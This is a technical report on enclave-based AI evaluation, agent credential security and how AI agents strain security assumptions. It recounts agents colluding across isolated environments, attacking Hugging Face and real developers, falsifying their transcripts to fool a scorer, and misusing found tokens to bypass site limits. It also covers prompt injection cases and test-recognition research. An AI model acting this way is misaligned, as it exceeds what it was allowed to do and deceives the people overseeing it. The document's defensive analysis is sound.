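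With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) counts the rehearsal as a success because each side could approve or refuse every computation. The rehearsal was better designed than the Gemini pilot in one respect, because the services that checked the attestation belonged to Microsoft and Nvidia, neither of which owned the model or the questions. But the researcher running the test could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would not accept for a secret model. The blacked-out code in 2026 was a response to this.

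Researchers at Cambridge took on the question of whether customers get the model that passed the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a protocol with three steps:

- The developer can compress the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement that the small version came from the large one.
- A second enclave runs the audit and publishes a signed statement linking the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. The statement goes into a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
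- When a customer uses the model, a third enclave checks that the hash of its weights matches the log. With each answer, it signs a statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

The customer can then confirm, without seeing the weights or the test, that the answer came from the audited model. This requires the developer to serve customers from enclaves too, which is a much bigger commitment than running a single evaluation.

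The team tested the audit with an 8-billion-weight Llama model in one of Amazon's enclaves, which could not use a GPU at the time. The model produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. According to the paper's price table, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU 12 cents, a ratio of about 48. The paper's opening pages put the enclave's cost at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but in the table 21.7 is the ratio between the unprotected processor and the GPU. The Gemini pilot avoided most of the enclave's extra cost by using a GPU with a confidential mode.

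Schnabl and colleagues also point out a trade-off for parties who can't agree on a chip maker. The parties can run the same audit on several makers' enclaves, and each reader can rely on the report from the maker they trust. But every enclave then holds the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any one of them exposes both.

### Looking inside the model

Sending prompts and collecting answers is simple, but an evaluator looking for a hidden goal wants to see activations, alter them and run another test based on the result. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) argued for giving outsiders this kind of secure access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a "glass-box" design for it. The model runs in an enclave, and the evaluator uses a standard set of instruments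 that return signals from inside the model but never the weights. All exports pass through a controlled route that limits how much anyone could extract. The paper describes three setups that divide trust differently between the parties.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has worked on a similar harness. The harness can record and alter activations, show which parts of the network handle each token, and calculate gradients with respect to the input.

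The signals can reveal the weights even when the weights themselves are withheld. Suppose part of a layer multiplies two incoming activations by secret weights a and b and adds the results. If the inputs are 1 and 2 and the output is 8, then a + 2b = 8. If the inputs are 3 and 1 and the output is 9, then 3a + b = 9. Anyone who sees both cases can work out that a = 2 and b = 3. A real layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights, and 8,192 sufficiently different observations would reveal them all in the same way. But those observations contain as many output values as there are weights, so the export limit still restricts the theft, as long as it applies to the total an evaluator has taken out and not just the latest result.

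Mutual approval is also harder when the evaluator chooses each experiment after seeing the last one. *INTCC* (2026), a framework for interactive work in enclaves, starts from the fact that attestation covers the enclave's initial state and can't approve a user's later actions in advance. Both sides could approve a fixed set of instruments at the start, let the evaluator combine them freely, and check the results before they leave the enclave. The developer's staff shouldn't read those results, because they would show what the evaluator suspects. Instead, a mutually approved program inside the enclave can check the size and type of each export, although it would miss a subtle leak that a person might notice.

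The ICML paper describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but says that developers still have to build and test the instruments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a similar gap between the secure auditing that is possible and what anyone has put into practice. The enclave technology is also less mature than "ready for production" suggests. When Trail of Bits audited Meta's system for private AI processing, which WhatsApp uses, it found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one problem in which the system loaded settings files after the chip had measured the software. An insider at Meta could have used those files to run malicious code without changing the measurements.

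### How much the enclave slows a model down

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown below 5 percent, citing a 2023 Nvidia article rather than measuring it in the pilot. An independent test of H100-generation chips, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), found a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most ordinary queries and almost none for larger models and long texts.

Interpretability tools, which record a model's internal values, cost far more. Pour Demain measured this on the platform of Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services, and the figures come from Tinfoil's account of the work. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report results for GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs. The enclave slowed ordinary use by 6.7 percent and use with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute, by 33.4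 percent. The post also gives timings for what appears to be another model, which it doesn't name:

| How the model runs | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Step by step, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Step by step, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Most of the extra slowdown comes from sending the GPU its instructions one at a time, not from the tool's own work. The main processor sends hundreds of small instructions to produce one token. Normally the software records this sequence once and replays it on the GPU with a single command. A replay would skip the tool's code, which has to copy out activations after each layer, so the software sends every instruction separately. Inside an enclave, the GPU calculates at full speed, but everything that passes between it and the main processor, including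 these instructions, must be encrypted and copied an extra time.

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that a single instruction on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips took 7.4 microseconds without protection and 26 with it. If a token takes 500 instructions, sending them takes 3.7 milliseconds without protection and 13 with it. Tinfoil suggests running only the layers under study step by step and replaying the rest, but nobody has built this yet.

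The percentages don't show the full slowdown. In the table, an evaluator's wait rises from 0.445 seconds for ordinary use outside an enclave to 2.168 seconds for vllm-lens inside one, which is almost five times as long. Most of that increase would occur without any enclave.

On Blackwell, the results depend heavily on the software. Verma and Drean, who also work for Tinfoil, measured an overhead as low as 1 percent for text generation with programs adapted to the confidential mode. An unadapted program had an overhead of about 30 percent under heavy load and more than 100 percent when it served few users at once. Most of these figures come from one run per setting. Phala, another enclave vendor, measured 13 to 22 percent on the same type of chip for models that use all their weights for every token. Both companies benefit from reporting low overhead, so their high figures are more believable.

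Even a one-third slowdown is tolerable for an evaluation, since a nine-hour test would take 12 hours. Lawyers and code reviewers take much longer, and Trask and colleagues call them the main bottleneck. Demand for their time may grow. According to MINT Research, an Illinois law will, from January 2028, require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance.

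### Acceptance checks

Each side can refuse to upload anything until the set-up passes that side's own checks, in addition to the ordinary checks of the certificate and the attestation report. *Confidential Inference Systems*, by Pattern Labs and Anthropic (2025), argues that the model owner and the data owner should each be able to confirm which program handles their secrets and track where those secrets go.

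The evaluator should accept only if:

- a service that the developer doesn't control has verified the report
- every program that can read the prompts is open to inspection, uses only approved functions or has no way to reach the network
- the chip's measurements cover settings files and anything else that can change how the software behaves
- the hash of the weights matches the version customers use, or an auditor has confirmed the match
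- the enclave encrypts the answers with the evaluator's key before they leave
- the agreement says what happens to partial results if the developer switches the enclave off

For the developer, the conditions are:

- the key to the weights goes only to an enclave running the approved software, and no unprotected backup of the weights exists
- the GPU's memory dumps and performance counters are off
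- the evaluator's code can't read the weights directly, and nobody can add code after approval
- results have a fixed format and a maximum size, and a running total covers all of the evaluator's sessions
- if the evaluator uses instruments, someone has tried to reconstruct a layer's weights from their output and failed within the export limit

Both sides should rehearse the whole procedure with mock assets first, including an early shutdown.

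### Models that need many machines

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one GPU. At 8 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need 13 GPUs of that type just to store them. Newer chips have more memory, and Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model of about that size, in confidential mode on a single server with eight Blackwell GPUs. The largest frontier models need several servers, and every connection between the chips must then be protected too.

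In confidential mode, H100-generation GPUs don't encrypt the direct links between them, but Blackwell GPUs do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their 2025 design. Traffic between servers travels over separate network equipment and needs its own encryption. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of many machines as their next goal.

Confidential mode also adds 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange between Blackwell GPUs, however small the message, according to Verma and Drean. A model with 80 layers that exchanges results twice per layer would take 1.6 to 2.4 milliseconds longer per token. Loading a model is slow too. Phala needed 287 seconds to load one with 120 billion weights using the standard software, although the hardware could have moved the data in well under a minute.

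Every processor and GPU in the cluster must pass attestation before it receives its part of the weights or prompts, because one altered machine could copy whatever passes through it. If a server fails partway through a test, its replacement must pass the same checks. Encryption doesn't hide the timing of traffic between machines, which Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 could reveal proprietary details of the model.

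The code may be the hardest part. Google could not replace all the proprietary functions in one of its smallest models in time for the pilot, and software that splits a much larger model across many machines is likely to contain more of them. Trask and colleagues plan to explore systems that hide the model's architecture by delaying when code runs. Until something like that works, evaluators of the largest models will have to trust more unseen code than AVERI did.

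## Which assumptions about the other party fail when it is an AI system

The theory behind the encrypted channel guarantees a secret key only between honest endpoints, meaning ones that follow the protocol and keep their secrets. Companies have long experience of judging whether people and ordinary programs meet that condition. A language model has no career to lose, as an employee does, and it may respond differently to the same request, whereas an ordinary program usually does the same thing when given the same input. Security staff therefore need to recheck some assumptions that they rarely write down.

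An AI system can have three roles in these sessions. As a client, it uses a credential to reach a server, for example when an agent runs an evaluator's test scripts, and it can misuse whatever that credential opens. As the model under test, it should connect to nothing outside the test, but it can act outside the test or mislead the evaluator. As a worker inside the protected network, it does a job like the engineer's, and the weights it debugs may be its own. In that role it is already past most of the barriers that stop a client or a model under test.

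### Two incidents in July 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face began with models that were being tested. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The attacks seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that a fault in the test had made impossible. METR used AI agents for much of the reading, and these often made mistakes, so the counts are approximate. They are unlikely to be wrong enough to change the overall findings.

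Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

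Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and most of the actions belong to one line of activity, so neither percentage is an estimate for ordinary use. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That explains only part of the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

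### A valid key no longer shows whose wishes are carried out

When a server accepts a certificate, its administrators treat the request as coming from the certificate's owner. With a person, this is usually right unless someone has stolen the key. But an AI agent can do what a stranger wants even when its key is safe and its machine is uncompromised.

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them. This is possible because a language model receives its operator's instructions, the documents it opens and the results from its tools as one series of tokens. Training makes the model likely to treat a document as something to read rather than as an order, but doesn't guarantee it.

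In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An outsider only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and the employee didn't have to open it. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, it could pass confidential material to the outsider. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. Every login would have been genuine, and binding Copilot's token to a private key would not have stopped the attack, because Copilot itself made the requests.

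AI systems can also produce such instructions. According to AISI, an agent tried in July to plant some where it expected other companies' automated tools to read and obey them.

The obvious defence is to filter what agents read. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires companies to hold all outside data in an isolated area until it has passed automated screening and human review. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so much of the work falls to the human reviewers. If an agent reads 5,000 documents a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, the company needs 21 full-time reviewers for that one agent.

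An agent can also use a credential in a way its issuer didn't intend. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a series of unintended actions by its models on outside websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two cases in which Mythos 5 used access tokens it found on public websites to get data that normally costs money. No attacker had planted anything. The model could not finish its task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Binding the tokens to a private key would not have stopped the model, because both sites gave tokens to any visitor's browser.

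Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes Anthropic's report as saying that these cases had minimal real-world impact. The company still cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. It also tested new blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools stopped every one, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Engineers already knew about those cases when they ran the test, so the result is little evidence that the tools would stop an unexpected one.

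A valid key still shows which credential a client used and, if the key is stored in hardware, which machine used it, and this is enough information to cut the client off.

### One credential may stand for a thousand copies

Audit logs, usage limits and staff rules all treat a credential as one actor. People sometimes break this assumption by sharing passwords, but an operator can start a thousand copies of an AI agent in moments. If the copies share an account, the log records all their activity under one user, and investigators can't tell from the credential which copy caused a problem.

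Agents can also share login details themselves. During AISI's July tests, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its GitHub account so that other agents on the same test could use them, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

Large numbers make rare misbehaviour likely. If an agent misuses its access in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one misuse in N runs is

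1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misuse, a thousand runs have a 63 percent chance of at least one misuse.

Dual authorisation adds very little protection when both approvers are copies of the same model, because their errors are not independent. If each reviewer misses 2 percent of malicious requests, two people with different habits will both miss about 0.04 percent of them. Two copies of one model share the same blind spots, so the second will probably miss whatever the first misses, and together they may miss close to 2 percent.

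In one case, copying can break the encryption itself. Operators often save a running machine's state and start several copies from it. If the machine had a TLS connection open, every copy has the same session key and the same message counter, so the next message from each is encrypted with the same stream of bits, s. Take two 4-bit messages, 1011 and 0110, and let s be 1100. The symbol ⊕ compares two strings and gives 1 wherever they differ:

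- 1011 ⊕ 1100 = 0111
- 0110 ⊕ 1100 = 1010

An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted messages gets 0111 ⊕ 1010 = 1101. Combining the two readable messages would give the same result, because s cancels out. If she can guess that the first message was 1011, she can recover the second by calculating 1101 ⊕ 1011 = 0110. Thomas Ristenpart and Scott Yilek described related failures in restored virtual machines in 2010. The remedy is for every copy to drop its inherited connections and complete a new handshake with fresh random numbers.

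Revocation survives copying well. Withdrawing a shared credential stops every copy that depends on it, provided the server also closes their open connections.

### Erasing the keys leaves the text behind

Forward secrecy protects recorded traffic once both machines have deleted their keys, but it doesn't protect readable copies at either end. An AI agent leaves more of these copies than a person reading a screen does.

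The session's text first goes into the agent's context, the text the model uses to choose each token. When the context fills up, the agent's software typically replaces it with a summary. The agent may also write notes to a memory file for later sessions. Its software keeps a log, the company that serves the model may keep another, and either log may end up in a backup or in the training data for a later model. A secret stays readable until the last of these copies is deleted. If the machines erase their session keys after an hour but the log lasts 90 days, a thief has an hour to steal the key and 90 days to find the text in the log.

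The investigations of 2026 show how much of an AI agent's activity remains on record. Weeks after the break-in, OpenAI could give METR more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. Anthropic had Claude reread 9.2 million stored transcripts to look for incidents in which models had wrongly reached the internet. The search found the four cases the company already knew about and nothing else as severe.

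Those searches are also the best argument against deleting everything, because without the logs nobody could have reconstructed either company's incidents. An agreement between a developer and an evaluator about who keeps the transcripts therefore has to cover the agent's context, notes and logs as well.

Investigators can't rely on logs alone if the agent can alter them. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. All the falsification it saw was small in scale and meant to deceive the scorer. Investigators should still give more weight to records made by a machine the agent can't reach, such as the gateway that counts outgoing data.

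### Agents may communicate outside their sessions

A secure protocol isolates sessions, so someone who learns one session key learns nothing about the others. Administrators tend to infer that two clients with separate connections also act separately. That is true only if the clients have no other way to communicate, including through any place that one can write to and another can read from.

About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated with each other even though they had separate environments. They divided the work and together reached milestones that METR thinks no single agent could have reached. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments made while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that METR randomly sampled had received a task that could be traced back to it. Anyone who had misled that agent might have steered hundreds of others.

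AISI's agents didn't need to run at the same time, because later ones picked up the accounts and written instructions that an earlier one had left in public. Ending a session, erasing its keys and starting again on a clean machine won't remove a message an agent left elsewhere.

Cooperating agents are another reason to limit a site's total exports as well as each session's. A site-wide egress cap is just as effective when agents cooperate, because it counts all the bits leaving the site regardless of which agents are working together.

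### The same weights can behave differently

Attestation gives a remote party the hash of the software and, in a careful design, of the weights. For an ordinary program, that is nearly enough to predict its behaviour, because someone can read the source code and work out what it does with each input. Nobody can work out what a model will do by reading its trillion weights. The hash shows that the running model is the one the evaluator tested, but the evaluator's confidence in its behaviour has to come from the tests.

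A model with the same hash can behave differently from one run to the next. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic studied the July incident by restarting Mythos 5 many times from one point in the transcript. The model began the attack in 83 percent of these replays, though its hash would have been the same in all of them. Three other models attacked in between 0 and 13 percent of replays.

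Asking the model doesn't help much either. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the model would agree that attacking was harmful and then attack. When AISI edited the summary Mythos 5 was working from to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall. When the model's reasoning about the target was wrong, it always mistook a real target for a simulated one, though innocent mistakes should sometimes go the other way.

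Even honest tests cannot rule out rare bad behaviour. If a model behaves well in all of n independent tests, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, that limit is about 0.3 percent. If the model runs a million times a day, up to 3,000 bad runs a day would still be consistent with the test result.

This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Apollo Research notes that when Anthropic suppressed signals inside two of its models that were linked to recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. One of Anthropic's newer tools found signs of such recognition 16 percent of the time, even though the model never mentioned it. Tests are also difficult to disguise. In an April experiment described on AISI's *Blog*, an agent inside one of the institute's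 sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) worked out AISI's name and a human operator's identity despite the institute's countermeasures.

In AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI says it can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. Mythos Preview also continued sabotage at about twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6.

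The hash still shows that nobody has swapped or altered the model since the test. It also makes the replays possible, since investigators can be sure they are restarting the same model.

### A hardened machine may not stay secure for long

Administrators harden a machine by installing every update, removing software it doesn't need and closing unused connections. After that, an attacker needs a flaw that nobody has published. Finding one used to take experts weeks or months, so a machine hardened before a four-hour session would very probably stay secure until the session ended.

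AI models are quickly getting better at hacking. In one narrow set of hacking tests, AISI found that the length of the tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks.

The simulated networks are easier targets than a well-defended company's network. AISI notes that they have no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alarms. The models would probably succeed less often against an alert security team.

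Tests on real products are more directly relevant to the search for new flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on challenges labelled easy, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are at best a rough guide to difficulty.

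If attackers find usable flaws at random, on average once every T hours, the chance that they find at least one during a session of t hours is 1 − e^(−t/T). A smaller T, meaning faster discovery, raises this chance.

| Average time to find a usable flaw | Four-hour session | One-week session |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.02% | 1% |
| One week | 2.4% | 63% |

The times are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Short sessions still help a lot, and an engineer's week-long debugging session becomes much harder to justify. The formula leaves out attackers who stockpile flaws in advance, and short sessions have never protected much against them.

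Developers can restrict who uses their best models for hacking, but this protection is temporary. According to AISI's Blog, recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in hacking skills. In the meantime, defenders can use the same tools. AISI's engineers have already used frontier models to search their own research platform for faulty settings, and a company that does this before every sensitive session may find a flaw before an attacker does.

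### Are these just insiders and malware?

Many security professionals would say that AI systems pose no new kind of problem, because companies have always had careless, deceived or dishonest employees and programs that did things their owners didn't want. The controls that Hurel and colleagues propose follow established principles such as least privilege (giving each party only the access its task needs) and "assume breach" (planning as if an attacker were already inside). Anthropic has collected cases of models altering records, hiding code changes and coaching a human to act for them, all things a dishonest employee could have done.

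AISI provides evidence both for and against this view. A careful human reviewer stopped the worst attempt in July, and the institute still recommends ordinary security practice as the most effective response. But it also says that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Each assumption has a familiar counterpart, but some of the comparisons are much better than others.

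| Assumption | Familiar counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A key identifies who is acting | An employee fooled by a fake email | Partly: one text can fool every copy, and a fresh copy doesn't remember the last deception |
| One credential means one actor | Colleagues who share a password | Well, except for the numbers |
| Deleting keys protects the past | An employee who remembers secrets | Better than well: operators can erase an agent's context and files |
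| Sessions are separate | Employees who conspire | Poorly |
| Measured software has known behaviour | A spy who passes a background check | Partly: a new model has no long record to check |
| A hardened machine outlasts the session | Hackers with unpublished flaws | Well, but AI models are quickly getting better at finding them |

The comparison between AI agents and human employees is weakest for conspiracy. Hundreds of employees would find it hard to organise a crime in secret, because each has something to lose and may gain by reporting the others. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the message board joined the attack within days, and METR found agents that took part even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also ran experiments that put their own task at risk to get information for the group. A security plan that relies on conspirators distrusting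 one another therefore needs another safeguard for agents.

Deterrence is weak for the same reason. Prison and dismissal deter people who think about their future, but nobody knows of a threat that works reliably on a model. The usual warning signs of a dishonest employee, such as debts or a grievance, don't apply either. In both July incidents the agents were trying to complete their assigned task, so an agent that is trying to do its job can be as dangerous as one with a grievance.

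In other respects, AI systems are easier to investigate and control than people. A company can read much of an agent's reasoning and rerun it a hundred times from just before an incident to see what it does, as Anthropic did. Investigators can't do this with a human suspect. A company can also stop every copy of a model at once, and can permanently confine an agent to one part of the network without raising employment law issues.

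An AI agent, unlike malware, is supposed to be on the machine, so security software that looks for programs that shouldn't be there can miss it. Rules that allow only signed code don't stop it either, because its code has a valid signature. Isolation and egress caps work equally well on malware and on agents, because they don't depend on recognising which program is responsible.

Most of the usual controls are still the right ones to use when the other party is an AI system, but they often provide less protection than expected. Controls that rely on vetting, deterrence or a second opinion from a similar AI system lose much of their value, while those that physically limit what any party can do remain useful.

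The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues) names misaligned models as an insider threat. It says the defences against them overlap substantially with those against hostile states, and it leaves measures specific to AI to a later version. Bandwidth limits and isolated networks do help against both threats, and the draft confines experiments run by AI models to areas outside the Weight Enclaves. But its vetting rules for trusted staff can't meaningfully be applied to a model, so a company following the draft would have to decide for itself which of the five staff levels, if any, fits an agent that does an engineer's job.

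## Giving an AI agent access without giving it the keys

An AI agent can use a credential without holding it. In the main design for this, a separate program called a credential broker holds the credentials and makes the connections, and the agent can only ask it to send something. For example, an evaluator's agent might have to send 500 test prompts to an unreleased model, grade the answers and return the scores. The agent would ask the broker to send each prompt, and the broker would use the credential to connect to the model.

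### If the agent holds an API key

The quickest set-up is to save an API key in a settings file on the agent's machine. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the key can then leak. The agent opens the file to work out how to connect, which puts the key in its context, and from there the key can spread to its notes, its logs and any code it writes. A prompt injection or an ordinary error may then make the agent reveal one of these copies, and whoever finds it can use the key until someone revokes it.

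Keys of this kind are still common. Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for these connections. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88 percent needed credentials. Fifty-three percent relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5 percent used OAuth.

### The same job through a broker

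With a broker, the job runs like this:

1. The researcher approves the job: one model, 500 requests, at most 2,000 tokens per answer, and six hours to finish.
2. The broker gets a short-lived token from the developer's login server. The token works only with a private key that the broker holds.
3. The agent sends the broker a message with a request number, say 137, and the text of the prompt. The message contains no password and no web address.
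4. The broker checks that the message comes from the agent it serves, that it has the right format, and that time and requests remain.
5. The broker marks request 137 as used before sending it. If the connection fails, the agent can ask for 137 again without using up another request.
6. The broker connects to the one address in its settings, checks the server's certificate, adds the token and signs the request.
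7. The developer's server checks the token and the signature, and runs the model.
8. The broker logs the exchange and passes on only the answer. It removes headers and error details that might reveal the token.
9. The agent grades answer 137 and moves on to the next prompt.

The separation matters because an instruction such as "never send more than 500 prompts" is only text in the agent's context. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* also puts the limits in the software and network around the agent instead of in its prompt. Bu's *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, posted to an IETF mailing list, argues that when a prompt injection has confused the agent, a separate component that uses the credentials still has its own narrow rules to enforce.

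| Event | Agent with an API key | Agent with a broker |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction asks for the credential | The agent can reveal it | The agent has nothing to reveal |
| An attacker takes over the agent | The attacker can copy the key and use it anywhere | The attacker can send requests only through the broker, within its limits |
| The agent makes a 501st request | The server answers, unless the developer has set a limit | The broker refuses |
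| The agent's logs leak | They may contain the key | They contain prompts and answers, but no key |
| The job ends | The key works until someone revokes it | The token expires |

The agent's own model often runs on another company's servers, so the agent needs a key to call it too. The healthcare design in *Caging the Agents* (2026) uses the same broker for this key as for the others. The agent calls an address on its own machine, and the broker adds the key and forwards the request.

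A broker protects the credential but not the prompts and answers, which the agent still sees. It would have kept METR's key from the attacker in March, but the attacker could still have used the models through the agent until the request budget ran out.

If the 500 prompts never change, the broker can store them and accept only their numbers, so even a hijacked agent can't send the model any other prompt. An ordinary script could then submit the numbers, leaving the agent only the grading. An agent that writes each prompt in response to the last answer needs more freedom, so it is harder to restrict.

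### A credential for one person, one agent and one task

OAuth lets a service limit a token to a "scope" such as files.read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a scope doesn't specify which documents the task needs, who may receive them, how many requests are reasonable or when the task is over. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack that this allowed, in which the attacker posted a message in a public GitHub repository. An agent that read it copied the contents of its user's private repositories into a public page, using a single token that covered every repository the user could reach.

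A delegated credential for the evaluation could be much narrower:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Person responsible | The researcher who signed it |
| Agent | Fingerprint of the public key made for this agent |
| Task | Send prompts to one named model and receive text |
| Budget | 500 requests |
| Expiry | 18:00 today, or earlier if the job finishes |
| Fresh approval needed for | Any other model version, or a larger budget |
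| Sub-agents | Allowed, one level deep |

Ganesan calls this a mandate. The researcher signs it with a passkey, a login key stored on a phone or computer. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a similar signed token and adds a gateway that tracks what changes during the job, such as the remaining budget and any revocation.

Someone has to choose the scope of the agent's access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that some systems let a model choose it by comparing the task with the available permissions. Cryptography can stop anyone from widening the scope later, but it can't correct a scope that was too broad from the start. For 500 prompts to one model, the researcher can easily write the scope by hand.

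### Sub-agents and copies

The agent might split the work among sub-agents. *AgentCap* lets it pass on a credential only if the new one has the same action and resource, and

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

where b is the request budget, e the expiry time and d the number of further levels allowed. The marks denote the sub-agent's values. Because d falls by at least one each time, every chain ends. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding infrastructure calculates these limits, so the agent can't negotiate them, and it also caps computing cost and the number of irreversible actions.

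The rule compares each sub-agent only with its parent, so on its own it would allow an agent with 500 requests to create five sub-agents with 500 each, or 2,500 in total. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) identifies a shared running balance as the missing requirement, because two sub-agents can hold the same permission when only one request is left. The simplest solution is for all sub-agents to use one broker with one counter. Alternatively, the broker can give each sub-agent 100 requests and deduct them from the parent's 500. If a sub-agent crashes after using 60, the broker should cancel its credential before returning the other 40 to the parent. Otherwise, a restarted copy could use them too.

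Every sub-agent should also have its own credential. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, cites a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification of every agent after it.

*AI Identity* (2026) notes that an operator can duplicate an agent's software or API key indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. Ganesan's design keeps the private key in hardware and adds a counter to each signed request. If a thief manages to copy the key when the counter is at 137, the agent and the thief will each send a request numbered 138. The server rejects whichever arrives second and revokes the credential. This also stops the real agent, and the server may already have accepted one request from the thief.

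The counter doesn't detect two copies of an agent that use the same broker, because the broker numbers all their requests in one series. The broker therefore has to identify each copy when it starts and give it a separate credential, with all copies sharing the same 500-request limit.

### Standards in late 2026

No finished standard covers the identity and authorisation of AI agents as a whole. Developers can combine older standards with several drafts:

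| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Get a token that names both a user and the program acting for them | IETF standard since 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describe permissions in detail | IETF standard since 2023 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Let a company's login server decide which services an agent may reach | IETF draft |
| Transaction Tokens for Agents | Carry the user's and agent's identities through a chain of services | Individual IETF draft, with no running budget |
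| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Explain how to apply existing standards to agents | Draft of the IETF's workload-identity group |
| Practice guide on agent identity | Show working examples | Planned by NIST |

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), is the most direct attempt. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program with its own identity. The July version (IETF, 2026) defines no new protocol, which should make it easier to adopt. The IETF's workload-identity group, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft as a basis for further work, which does not mean the group approves its contents. In April, the draft's security section still read "TODO Security", according to *AI Identity*.

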